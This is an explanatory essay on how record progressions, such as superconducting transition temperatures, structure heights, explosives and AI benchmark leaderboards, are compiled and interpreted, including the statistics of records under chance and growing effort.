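# Using Record Progressions to Measure Technological Progress

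## What a record progression is and why people use one

A record progression is the series of best results so far in some category, each with its date. Land speed, building height, marathon times and the strength of chess programs all have one. Sports fans keep these lists out of interest in the records themselves. People who study technology use them to measure how fast a whole technology is advancing, and some compare the progressions of different technologies. Whether these uses are sound depends largely on information that the lists don't include.

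### Attempts, records and the running maximum

An attempt is one try at the category, whether or not it sets a record: one timed run, one sample cooled in a laboratory, one run of a program on a test. A record is a result better than every earlier result in the same category, so a tie does not count. The record series, or record progression, consists of the successive records with their dates. If the results arrive in the order x1, x2, x3 and so on, the record standing after n attempts is the running maximum:

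x*(n) = max(x1, ..., xn)

Attempt n sets a record exactly when xn is greater than x*(n−1), the maximum of the earlier attempts. Where a lower number is better, one can use the minimum instead or take the reciprocal of the quantity. Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues compared 171 record series from sport, games, biology and technology in *On the Records* (2017), and converted running times into speeds so that every series would rise.

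Superconductors, the running example here, are materials that carry electric current with no resistance below a transition temperature. Physicists have sought materials with higher transition temperatures for over a century. They measure these temperatures in kelvin (K), which start at absolute zero and have steps the size of a Celsius degree; 0 °C is 273.15 K. In *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) squeezed a lanthanum-scandium alloy and a hydrogen-rich compound between diamonds and measured the temperature at which resistance dropped. Four of their diamond cells gave 295, 283, 298 and 295 K, so the running maximum in that order is 295, 295, 298 and 298 K. A record list keeps only the first and third results and drops the others, including the 283 K result that helps show how much such samples vary.

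A running maximum never falls, so it can overstate the frontier, the best performance available at a given date, after the frontier drops. The research group AI Impacts, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), compiled one series for the tallest structure ever built and another for the tallest standing at each date. Beauvais Cathedral in 1569 and two churches in the 1870s set records in the second series but not in the first, because taller structures had since come down. A record can also understate the frontier. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the group recorded the best thing known at each date, not the best thing possible, so a result that nobody published leaves the record below the frontier.

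### The highest superconducting temperature

Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, in mercury at about 4 K. The main steps since then follow, with pressures in gigapascals (GPa). One GPa is about ten thousand times atmospheric pressure.

| Year | Material | Transition temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | mercury | 4 K | ordinary |
| 1941 | niobium nitride | 16 K | ordinary |
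| 1973 | niobium-germanium | 23 K | ordinary |
| 1986 | lanthanum-barium-copper oxide | 35 K | ordinary |
| 1987 | yttrium-barium-copper oxide | 93 K | ordinary |
| 1988 | thallium-containing copper oxide | 127 K | ordinary |
| 1993 | mercury-containing copper oxide | 133 K | ordinary |
| 1993 | the same oxide, compressed | 164 K | 31 GPa |
| 2015 | hydrogen sulfide | 203 K | 150 GPa |
| 2019 | lanthanum hydride | 250 K | about 180 GPa |
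| 2025 | lanthanum-scandium hydride | 298 K | 260 GPa |
| 2026 | the 1993 oxide, compressed and then released | 151 K | ordinary |

*Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, by AI Impacts, splits the record series as it stood in 2015 into two straight trends. The record rose by about 0.41 K a year up to the lanthanum compound of 1986, and by 5.7 K a year from then on. AI Impacts associates the change of pace with the yttrium compound of 1987. Each rate is the rise between a trend's first and last points divided by the years between them, with no fitted line. For the earlier trend, the record rose from 4 K to 35 K in 75 years, which gives 0.41 K a year.

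The rate of 5.7 K a year fits a rise from 35 K in 1986 to 203 K in 2015, but the 203 K record belongs to hydrogen sulfide under 150 GPa. At ordinary pressure, the record in 2015 was still the 133 K set in 1993, which gives a rate of about 3.3 K a year over the same period. Neither rate is a mistake, because they belong to different categories, "any pressure" and "ordinary pressure". The last row of the table is a record only at ordinary pressure.

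The series shows that particular materials superconduct at particular temperatures and pressures. An engineer who wants to lay a cable also needs to know what the material costs, how much is made and whether cables made from it work in the field, and transition temperatures don't reveal any of this. Noe, Puig and colleagues (2026), in *Superconducting high-power cables and lines*, put the price of high-temperature superconducting tape at 80 to 100 euros for enough to carry a thousand amperes over one metre, and world output at 3,000 to 5,000 km a year. Cables made from the tape have passed long field tests, but they have not broken into the commercial market more than 35 years after the discovery of high-temperature superconductivity.

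The temperatures do not even predict which material manufacturers will choose. The first generation of tape used a bismuth compound with a transition temperature of about 110 K. Cable makers have since moved to tapes of the yttrium family because they perform better and cost less, even though their transition temperature is lower. Sumitomo Electric stopped making the bismuth tape in 2024 for lack of demand, according to the National Academies' *The Current Status and Future Direction of High-Magnetic-Field Science and Technology* (2024). Niobium-titanium, the alloy in the magnets of hospital scanners, never held the temperature record. It superconducts only below about 10 K, and niobium nitride had already reached 16 K when researchers discovered the alloy in the early 1960s. Two decades of work on niobium-titanium wire, mostly for particle accelerators, made it the only superconductor that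 industry produces by the tonne.

The material that set the 2026 record is very far from being a wire. *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature* (Dumé, 2026) reports samples 50 to 80 thousandths of a millimetre across, which stayed in the record-setting state for at least three days when held at 77 K.

A record progression also omits the number of attempts. Between 2010 and 2014, a Japanese government project put more than 40 researchers to work on finding new superconductors, with a transition temperature above 77 K as its first target. They examined over a thousand materials, of which about 3 percent superconducted, none above 58 K (Hosono, Tanabe and colleagues, 2015, *Exploration of new superconductors and functional materials, and fabrication of superconducting tapes*). A chart of records would look the same if the project had never happened. The project was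 unusual only in that its members published a list of some 700 failures, which researchers in this field do not normally do. Song and colleagues mention roughly ten attempts at lower pressures that gave no improvement before they raised the pressure to 260 GPa, and the series omits those too.

Transition temperature is the headline metric of superconductivity, the single number people use to report the technology's progress publicly. When someone quotes it to show how useful superconductors have become, they are using it as a proxy, a quantity measured in place of another that cannot be measured directly.

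### Why people use records anyway

People who work with records mostly know about these gaps. Their case for using records anyway is largely practical and fairly good.

People who set records usually want them known, so records are public and easy to collect. AI Impacts chose its metrics partly by how easily it could find clear data, and often set a metric aside when it could not. Cost per unit of performance might be a better measure of most technologies, but finding it requires searching price lists and company accounts, which may not survive. Records also go back a long way. AI Impacts counts about 110 years of data for superconducting temperature and 100 for land speed, and the land speed series includes plateaus of 12, 24 and 27 years. A reader with only the most recent decade of data cannot tell whether progress has paused or ended.

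Record claims also get more scrutiny than most laboratory results, because they attract people who want to prove them wrong. In 1987 some researchers reported superconductivity at room temperature and above, but others could not confirm it. *A Brief Review of Recent Superconductivity Research at NIST* (1989), from the US standards institute, gives the highest value at the end of 1987 as 95 K. In July 2023 a group announced that a material named LK-99 superconducted at temperatures up to 127 °C. *A Conversation with Leslie Schoop* (Lemonick, 2024) describes how, within months, other scientists had traced the effect to magnetism from impurities. Small samples can limit this checking. Those in the 298 K experiments measured 10 to 20 thousandths of a millimetre, which restricted magnetic measurements, so Song and colleagues relied on zero resistance and on the way a magnetic field lowered the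 transition temperature.

Finally, a record can settle an argument about limits. Before 1986, the prevailing theory seemed to limit superconductivity to temperatures below about 30 K. A single material that superconducted at 35 K disproved that limit, which an average over many materials could not have done.

Historians of technology use record progressions to date when something became achievable and to find periods of stagnation. Forecasters use them as precedents. AI Impacts, for example, gathered 38 trends, many of them records, to judge how likely AI is to advance in sudden jumps. Others plot the best AI score against time. An early example is the year-end rating of the best chess program, which AI Impacts tracked from 1984 to 2018.

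### Three claims a record may have to support

I think much of the disagreement over records comes from conflating three claims: that something is now possible, that the technology as a whole has improved, and that it improves at a certain speed.

Showing that something is possible takes the least evidence. One sound result is enough, provided that whoever cites it also states the conditions. "Superconductivity is possible at 298 K" is true of a speck of material under pressures that Physics World, in *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures*, compares to those at the centre of the Earth. Without the pressure, the sentence becomes a claim about a different category, where the record is half as high. A record proves that a level can be reached, but the lack of one doesn't prove that it can't, because it may only mean that nobody has tried hard enough.

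To claim from a record that a technology as a whole has improved, one needs evidence that the rest of the technology improves along with its best result. In superconductivity, each has improved without the other. The record at ordinary pressure did not change between 1993 and 2026, but manufacturers learned to make tape by the hundred kilometres, and Noe and colleagues describe falling costs for a given performance. Meanwhile, the high-pressure record rose by well over a hundred kelvin without improving cables. Berdahl and colleagues found a similar difference between the record and the wider field in the New York City Marathon. The course record fell by 15 percent in the race's first five years and by only 5 percent over the next forty. While the record was changing slowly, the times of the top hundred finishers bunched together in the early 1980s and then spread out again.

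A claim about speed needs all of this, plus trustworthy dates, a category that stays the same throughout, and a reason for choosing the period measured. The record temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure rose by 14 K a year from 1986 to 1993 and by about half a kelvin a year from 1993 to 2026. The average over the whole forty years is 2.9 K a year, which matches neither period. Even a steady rate may owe more to a growing number of people searching than to better search methods.

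### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Measuring the speed of progress also requires subtracting one record from another, and the difference is meaningful only on some scales. In 1946, the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens proposed the usual classification of scales, which groups them by the comparisons they allow.

On an ordinal scale, only order has meaning. Suppose a laboratory had no thermometer and could establish only which of two materials starts to superconduct first as both cool. It could still rank every material and identify each new record on the day it happened, but it could not determine whether one record beat the last by a little or a lot. Because the dates of records stay the same under any rescaling that preserves order, Berdahl and colleagues could compare the timing of records across fields that share no unit.

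On an interval scale such as Celsius, differences have meaning as well. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C equals the step from 20 °C to 30 °C. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero of the scale is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50 and 68, which are no longer in a ratio of two to one. A ratio scale has a true zero, so multiples have meaning too. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, and on it the two temperatures are 283 K and 293 K, a difference of about 3.5 percent. Likewise, the 298 K record is about double the 151 K one, though this isn't obvious from the Celsius values of 25 °C and −122 °C.

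The type of scale a record is measured on determines which calculations are meaningful. Calculating a rate in degrees per year, or comparing two such rates, requires only an interval scale. An increase from 0.41 to 5.7 K a year is fourteenfold in Fahrenheit as well. Percentage growth and doubling times require a ratio scale, which chess ratings lack. The ratings predict results from the difference between two players, so adding a thousand points to everybody's rating would change no prediction. We can therefore say that the best program gained 50 points in a year, but not that it became 2 percent better.

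The Kelvin scale has a true zero, so it gives meaningful ratios of temperature, but those ratios don't measure usefulness. The 58 K gained between 1986 and 1987 raised the superconducting record above 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, which is far simpler to cool with than the coolants needed before. The 95 K gap between hydrogen sulfide and the lanthanum-scandium hydride has not yet made any cable easier to cool, because both materials superconduct only in a diamond press.

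## Choosing the metric and compiling the series

Physicists agree on transition temperature as the number to report for a superconductor, but most technologies have no agreed metric. Whoever compiles a series has to choose one, then decide which results are eligible, which claims to believe, how to date each record, and what to do where sources are lacking. Any of these decisions can make a famous leap look like ordinary progress, or the reverse.

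### The quantity

A cotton gin separates cotton fibres from their seeds. AI Impacts lists eight things that a better gin might improve. Four are amounts of cotton ginned: per minute in a perfect laboratory test, per day by real users, per worker per day, and per worker per day adjusted for the quality of the cotton and of the workers. The other four are the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, the number of injuries, the number of gins in use and the value of cotton. These descriptions are still too vague to work from, because whoever compiles the series must also decide which sources to accept, for instance any found within a day of searching.

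Gin owners presumably cared most about the cost of a dollar's worth of cotton, but AI Impacts had no good data on that. Its *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* instead used pounds of cotton per person per day, which sources often report. This proxy counts workers but not water power, so a water-powered gin scores well. A gin that cleans 200 pounds with two workers scores the same as one that cleans 100 pounds with one worker, although an owner would have to buy two of the smaller machines to match it. The proxy also leaves out injuries and damage to the fibre. Textile makers complained about the damage after Eli Whitney introduced his gin in 1793.

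Whitney's gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend in pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. AI Impacts tentatively doubts that it was a century or more ahead in cost, though it may have been ahead by less. Most plantations had one of the new gins within five years. But some growers kept the older foot-powered gin for at least another sixty years, and US cotton production grew at about the same pace before 1793 as after. The production figures are weak evidence, since something other than ginning may have limited the harvest.

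With explosives, the choice of quantity matters far more. In energy per weight, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the Fat Man bomb of 1945 about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend. The costs look quite different. Here they are in 2014 dollars, for the energy of one ton of TNT:

| Explosive | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
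| Atomic bombs to 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, with development costs | $111,000 |

The last figure spreads about $20 billion over nine bombs of 20 kilotons each. On these numbers, the atomic bomb was not cheaper than conventional explosives, but the numbers are poor. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive, while those for atomic bombs cover the whole weapon. The $16,800 figure comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked an airman just before take-off what the bomb cost, and the airman said about $25 million. AI Impacts concludes only that it found no clear gain in cost-effectiveness.

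AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a possible reason for the contrast. People search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and they usually find plenty of small ones, so progress there is smoother. If that is right, a compiler who picks a metric because its chart looks dramatic will tend to pick one that mattered less to users. It is safer to choose the metric before plotting anything, based on what users were paying for. With enough freedom in choosing the metric, one can find a jump anywhere. AI Impacts gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street, which jumped around the time her household discovered a cheap shop.

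The series also has to measure the same quantity throughout, and a column heading doesn't guarantee that. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) compiled 206 series from 1.74 million listings of electronic components but withheld two of the series. In one, the "current rating" of certain transistors sometimes meant the current a part can carry, where more is better, and sometimes the current that leaks through it, where less is better.

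### The category and its rules

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* needed four series, even though height in metres seems like a clear metric, because the record depends on which structures count.

| Category | Eiffel Tower, 1889 | Burj Khalifa, 2009–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tallest structure ever built | about 10,000 years | no jump of ten years or more |
| Tallest freestanding structure ever built | about 10,000 years | 32 years |
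| Tallest freestanding structure then standing | 54 years | 35 years |
| Tallest building ever built | not eligible | 90 years |

The Eiffel Tower is 300 m high in every row, but the rows differ in the record it had to beat and how fast that record had been rising. If the record counts all structures ever built, it rose by less than 17 m between Lincoln Cathedral in 1311 and the Washington Monument in 1884. At that rate, another 131 m would have taken thousands of years. If the record counts only structures standing at the time, it had fallen when medieval spires came down, and builders were raising it again. It rose from 147.3 m in 1874 to 169.3 m in 1884, or 2.2 m a year. At that rate, the Eiffel Tower's extra height would have taken about 59 years instead of the five it took.

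The last row excludes the Eiffel Tower because it does not qualify as a building. CVU's *Eiffel Tower*, an entry in a database of tall buildings, states that usable floors must occupy at least half of a building's height, and the tower has only three floors. Without it, New York's Singer Building of 1908 is credited with a jump of 383 years, although it was less than two-thirds as high as the Eiffel Tower, which had been standing for 19 years.

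The Burj Khalifa, in Dubai, benefits from the same rule. To become the tallest building, it had to beat Taipei 101, at 509 m, but to become the tallest structure of any kind it had to beat radio and television masts supported by guy wires, one of which had reached 629 m by 1963.

The right category depends on the question. An engineer interested in what steel can do might want all structures, and a developer only buildings. Whoever compiles the series should first write down the rule for what counts, then apply it to old and new candidates alike, including the awkward ones. For example, one oil platform stands 610 m above the sea floor, and whether it was ever the tallest freestanding structure depends on whether height under water counts. AI Impacts decided not to count underwater height.

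### Verification, dates and gaps

Most of the claims that AI Impacts found about eighteenth-century cotton gins were second- or third-hand. The researchers judged whether each claim was credible and used only the credible ones in their calculations. They say they would not be surprised if some of these judgments were wrong. Their charts still show the rejected claims, marked as such, so a reader who disagrees can see what difference they would make. I think anyone who compiles a record series should do this, because a false claim that enters a running maximum stays there until a higher figure replaces it.

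To limit the effect of bad entries, M'Hamdi and Jeong take the 99th percentile of each year's listed values instead of the best value, then take the running maximum of those percentiles. They use only years with at least 40 values, and only series with at least eight such years. In a year with thousands of listings, one misprint barely changes the percentile, but one outstanding product barely changes it either. The method therefore suits questions about what manufacturers offer better than questions about what is possible.

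Compilers also need a rule for dating each record. AI Impacts dates each gin by when somebody made the claim about it, because invention dates are hard to find and much of the improvement happened between the named inventions. A gin in the series may therefore be older than its date. Even a modern skyscraper can have two dates, as the Burj Khalifa does in AI Impacts' data, where it appears under 2009 in the series of structures and under 2010 in the series of buildings.

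When a source is vague, AI Impacts reports the highest value it is confident of and dates it as late as the evidence allows. It records a machine that achieved between 10 and 12 units as 10, and dates an improvement made between 2010 and 2015 to 2015. These conventions avoid overstating a record or dating it too early, but they can exaggerate the advance that follows. If the machine achieved 12, the increase to its successor looks two units larger than it was, and if the improvement came in 2010, its successor seems to have followed up to five years sooner than it did. AI Impacts therefore mentions the less certain value where it would change the assessment of the next point.

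Missing records do similar damage, because all the progress made during a gap is attributed to the next machine on record. The foot gin of 1747 and Joseph Eve's self-feeding gin of 1788 each look like jumps of more than a thousand years, but AI Impacts suspects that this is because it doesn't know of earlier gins. For Whitney's gin, the researchers had credible figures only for improved versions from about two years later, but they could still set limits on the size of the jump. It was 25 years if the original was as good as those versions, and 13 years if the original made only half of the improvement from Eve's gin to them.

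Some gaps in a series can be left unfilled. The explosives series is missing many improvements between the years 800 and 1942, but AI Impacts checked that no explosive before Fat Man released more energy per weight than hexanitrobenzene, the last one in the series. That check was enough to measure the size of the jump to Fat Man, but the missing improvements make the series unsuitable for finding periods of stagnation.

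### What to keep besides the records

The Japanese project that tested over a thousand materials does not appear in the superconductor series. Anyone starting a new series can avoid losing this kind of information by logging failed attempts, the number of entrants, the money they spent and the typical result. These are much easier to collect at the time than to reconstruct decades later.

Some fields already keep results that did not set a record. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) covers 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, protein structures, AI tests and Formula 1 racing. Most of the solutions, 5.8 million, came from Kaggle, a site that runs data-science competitions. AI Impacts collected results below the record only sporadically. It warns that its chart of altitudes, which includes many such results, gives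 an incomplete picture of progress within each type of craft.

The typical result can be far from the best. In the examples that Yin and Wang plot, the median of all results rises only modestly as a task goes on, and poor solutions remain common to the end. M'Hamdi and Jeong measured the share of component listings that came within three-quarters of the frontier. Across the 29 series they studied most closely, the median share was 1.46 percent. They counted listings, not sales, so it doesn't show what customers bought.

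What entrants could see matters as well as how many there were. In one series of programming contests, everyone could at first read and copy the best solution so far, but later contests hid all solutions for the first two days. Yin and Wang found that the open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as the closed ones over the same interval. Someone who knew only the dates of the records might have attributed the difference to better programmers. The compiler should also note what spending figures cover, since including development costs makes the early atomic bombs more than six times as expensive.

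### Counting by date or by attempt

With the failures in hand, one can put either dates or attempts on the horizontal axis. If N(t) is the number of attempts made by date t, the two versions of the series are related by

record at date t = x*(N(t))

where x*(n) is, as before, the best of the first n results. The rise per year is therefore the rise per attempt multiplied by the attempts per year. Suppose that a field sets one record in every 50 attempts, and that its researchers make 10 attempts a year for a decade and then 100 a year. By attempt, nothing changes. By date, records come every five years and then every six months, and a reader of the dated series would conclude that progress had sped up tenfold.

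Yin and Wang count by attempt to measure how long a search goes on before it yields another record. M'Hamdi and Jeong count by calendar year to compare the frontier with the other products on sale at the time. Forecasts and comparisons between technologies also need dates, and for most historical series only the dates survive.

Counting attempts also has a weakness, because some attempts take more effort than others. A Kaggle upload counts the same as an entry in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures. Even within one field, the thousandth attempt may cost far more than the first. The number of attempts is a better guide to effort than the number of years, but spending may be better than either.

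### Eligibility rules for AI records

AI records need the same decisions, and the margins are so small that the rules often determine the winner. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of nine benchmarks, or standard tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) announced on 28 October that a Google model had taken the lead. The leading scores that day, and the cost of running each model on one task of the index, were:

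| Model | Reasoning effort | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | 59 | $7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | max | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | max | 57 | $6.25 |

Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reports that Google had opened Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders. Carbon held the record among all models, while Claude Opus 5.5 held it among publicly available ones. GPT-6 Astra would hold the record among these three models under a limit of $7 a task. As with superconductors at any pressure and at ordinary pressure, the remedy is to keep separate, labeled series.

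A model's date also depends on who has access to it. Google announced Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, but did not make it widely available until 13 October. Developers also finish models and start using them internally before any release. Google wrote that its own teams had seen Carbon run for days at a time, but a compiler would need to know when that began. The date of internal completion would be best for a claim about what AI can do, but outsiders can rarely establish it. The date an independent tester first scored the model is a workable substitute. For a claim about what people can use, the right date is that of public release. Careful compilers record each of these dates in a separate column.

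A model's reasoning effort setting controls how much it works through a problem before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the same model separately at each setting, and the setting can matter as much as the version. On one leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1767 at "max", while the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1753 at the lower "xhigh" setting, although the margins of error overlap. Artificial Analysis lets each reasoning model write as much as its developer allows, so a record also reflects that limit. The compiler can take each model's best setting or hold cost constant, but should not switch between them within a series.

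Cost needs a definition too. The costs in the table use Google's standard prices, but Google was offering Carbon at half price with no confirmed end date. A cost limit can change the record by more than a point or two. The programmer Simon Willison described an Artificial Analysis chart that predates the October version of the index. On it, a DeepSeek model scored 50 at about three cents a task, and the models that beat it cost between 40 cents and $3 a task.

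A compiler must also decide whether the series tracks models or products built around them. Artificial Analysis has a separate index for coding agents, which scores a model together with the software that runs it. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, which divides work between Anthropic and OpenAI models, came within two points of Claude Opus 5.5 on that index at half the cost. It could hold a record in a series of products, but it does not belong in a series of single models.

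Benchmarks change more often than units such as the metre or the kelvin. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports that top models scored 50 on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, compared with 73 on the previous version. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis upgraded three of the tests, removed one and changed the weights. The top score was 63 in August, and in October Carbon led version 5 with 59. Joining these scores into one series would show the frontier falling twice while the models improved.

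Rescoring the old models under the new rules avoids this problem. Artificial Analysis did so in August, when it replaced some of the AI models that grade answers. Most scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points, which is more than Carbon's lead in October. Each rescored result should keep its model's release date. Version 5 came out one day before Carbon took the lead on it, so a series ordered by scoring date would have almost no history.

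Some AI models set records by margins smaller than the uncertainty in their scores. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks records for reasoning and non-reasoning models separately. Among non-reasoning models, GPT-4 scored 126.19 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus took the record almost a year later with 126.51. Epoch's uncertainty interval for GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130. Claude 3 Opus counts as a record in a running maximum, but the intervals are too wide to tell which model was better.

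## What chance and growing effort alone do to a record

Claude 3 Opus's lead of a third of a point over GPT-4 may have been luck. Luck can also produce a series of records in a field where nobody gets any better, and the records can keep rising for decades if more people try each year. To judge whether a real series reflects progress, we need to know how it would look without any, and we can work out most of that from probability theory.

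### How often records occur

Suppose every attempt is an independent draw from the same probability distribution. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, derives the chance of a record from symmetry. Each of the first n attempts is equally likely to be the best, because they differ only in their order, so the nth attempt has a 1/n chance of setting a record. The tenth attempt has a 10 percent chance and the thousandth a 0.1 percent chance.

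Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records in n attempts, with the first attempt counting as a record:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The sum is 5.2 records for 100 attempts, 7.5 for 1,000 and 14.4 for a million, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds only about 2.3 records. If a field keeps setting one record in every 50 attempts, like the imaginary field used earlier to compare dates with attempts, its results can't be coming from a fixed distribution.

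If attempts are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the nth attempt sets a record with probability 1/n, whatever that distribution is. Only the order of the results determines which attempts are records, and replacing each result with its percentile, the share of the distribution below it, preserves that order. The percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any continuous distribution. An attempt at percentile u beats all n−1 earlier ones with probability u^(n−1), and averaging this over all values of u gives 1/n.

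The distribution has to be continuous so that two attempts never tie. A test with 50 questions has only 51 possible scores, so it cannot produce more than 51 records however many people take it. Rounding also creates ties. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) describes temperatures that American weather stations logged in whole degrees Fahrenheit. The rounding changed the number of record temperatures enough that it could have hidden an effect of global warming. Rounding matters most when the quantity has an upper limit, because late records then tend to be tiny improvements.

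Under these assumptions, whether one attempt sets a record does not affect the chance that the next one will. We can use this independence to calculate the standard deviation of the number of records, which is 2.4 for 1,000 attempts. Five or ten records would therefore be unremarkable, but twenty would be strong evidence that something had changed.

The waits between records vary widely. After n attempts, the chance that the current record will still stand when the total reaches m is n/m, because it survives only if the best of all m attempts was among the first n. The record has a 50% chance of surviving until the number of attempts doubles, and a 10% chance of surviving until that number grows tenfold. These odds fall so slowly that the average wait is infinite. Long plateaus are therefore normal when the distribution is fixed, and a plateau alone is poor evidence that a technology has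 reached its limit.

The same reasoning applies to the Japanese project that tested over a thousand materials without setting a superconductivity record. Yin and Wang have transition temperatures for about 20,000 materials. If 20,000 materials had been tested before the project, and its thousand were drawn from the same distribution, the chance that any of them would set a record would have been 1,000 in 21,000, or just under 5 percent. The lack of a record is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the search.

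### How far the record rises

The distribution that attempts come from affects the size of records but not their timing. One can estimate the record after N attempts by finding the level that only one attempt in N exceeds. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves a precise version of this rule. As N grows, the product of N and the chance that a new attempt would beat the current record settles into a distribution with an average of 1, whatever continuous distribution the attempts come from.

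For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x). Setting that equal to 1/N gives a record of about ln N after N draws. For a power-law (Pareto) distribution, the chance of exceeding x is x^(−a) for any x above 1, so the record is about N^(1/a). A lower a means a thicker upper tail and more extreme results. For a normal distribution, the chance of being more than x standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), so the record is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean.

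| Attempts (N) | Normal: √(2 ln N) | Exponential: ln N | Power law with a = 2: √N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 1 million | 5.3 | 13.8 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 6.4 | 20.7 | 31,600 |

These values are rough. The best of 100 normal draws averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, not 3.0, and the best of 100 draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1 averages 5.2. The expected number of records in 100 attempts is also 5.2. The two figures match because exponential results that exceed any given level exceed it by 1 on average, so each record adds 1 on average. If the distribution has an upper limit, the record approaches it slowly. With results spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 99 averages 0.99 and the best of 999 averages 0.999.

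The tail also determines how erratic a single series is. After a million exponential attempts, the record has an 80 percent chance of lying between 13.0 and 16.1. After a million power-law attempts with a = 2, the 80 percent range is about 660 to 3,080. With the power-law tail, two fields with identical prospects and effort could easily have records that differ by a factor of three.

### Attempts that double every year

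Suppose a field has made 1,000 attempts, the total doubles each year, and nothing else changes. The total after t years is N = 1,000 × 2^t, which is about a million after ten years and about a billion after twenty. The last three rows of the table therefore show the record at the start, after ten years and after twenty.

With the exponential distribution, each doubling adds ln 2 to the record, so it rises linearly by 0.69 a year. With the power law and a = 2, each doubling multiplies the record by √2, so it grows 41 percent a year and about a thousandfold over twenty years, while the median attempt stays at 1.4. Someone who plotted these power-law records on a logarithmic chart would see a steady exponential trend, apart from the erratic jumps, and might well conclude that the technology was improving by 41 percent a year. With a normal distribution, the record rises more slowly over time,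 by about 1.5 standard deviations in the first decade and 1.2 in the second.

The timing of records is the same in all three cases. Half of all attempts so far took place in the latest year, so that year has a one-half chance of containing a new record. The shape of the curve depends on the tail, which can't be determined from a list of records, so the curve alone can't show whether attempts improved.

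### Growing populations and improving ones

The one-half chance is a special case of a model that the statistician M. C. K. Yang published in 1975. Yang wanted to know whether a growing population could explain why athletes kept breaking Olympic records. In the model, a fresh group of contenders competes in each period, and all of them draw from the same fixed distribution. The best performer so far is equally likely to be any contender to date. The chance that the latest period contains a record is therefore its share of all contenders:

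chance of a record in period n = N_n / (N_1 + N_2 + ... + N_n)

If the number of contenders grows by a factor of g each period, the latest period's share of all contenders so far tends to 1 − 1/g. When only chance separates the contenders, this share is also the probability that the latest period sets a record. The rate of new records therefore settles at a constant, whereas it would keep falling if the number of contenders stayed the same each period.

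According to Krug, Yang estimated that the population grew by a factor of about 1.08 from one Olympic Games to the next. The formula then gives a 7.4 percent chance of a record in each event at each Games, or about one record per event every 54 years. Athletes broke records far more often than that, so Yang concluded that population growth was too slow to explain them. The formula holds for every continuous distribution of talent, so an unusual distribution can't easily explain the extra records. The growth factor is the weakest part of the argument, because the number of people who train seriously for a sport can grow faster than the population. But that number would have to double every four years to produce a record at every second Games.

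In the 1980s Ballerini and Resnick took up the alternative, that the athletes themselves improve. In their linear drift model, the result of attempt n is

X_n = Y_n + cn

where Y_n is a draw from a fixed distribution and c is the improvement from one attempt to the next. As long as the fixed distribution has a finite mean, the chance of a record settles at a constant value above zero.

*Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (Franke, Wergen and Krug, 2010) gives an exact formula for the chance of a record in one case, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is nearly exponential. If the trend rises by c per attempt, the chance that attempt n is a record is (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc)), which tends to 1 − e^(−c) as n grows. With c = 0.1, the tenth attempt has a 15 percent chance of being a record, compared with 10 percent without the trend, and the hundredth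 has a 9.5 percent chance, compared with 1 percent. Slow improvement therefore has little effect on the timing of early records but largely determines the timing of later ones.

The effect of drift again depends on the tail. Franke and colleagues find that, while the total improvement is still small compared with the spread of results, drift raises the chance of a record by an amount that grows with n if results have an upper limit, stays at about c/2 for an exponential distribution with mean 1, and shrinks for a power law. In a heavy-tailed field, records are set by rare, extremely large results, and a modest improvement in every attempt does little to beat them. If the power law's exponent a is below 1, drift makes no difference in the long run.

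If performances follow a Gumbel distribution, no amount of data on yearly bests can distinguish growing effort from improvement. The best of g Gumbel draws has exactly the same distribution as a single draw with ln g added, so a year with twice as many contenders looks just like a year with the same number of contenders who are all better by 0.69. Yang's record rate, 1 − 1/g, therefore equals the drift model's rate when c = ln g.

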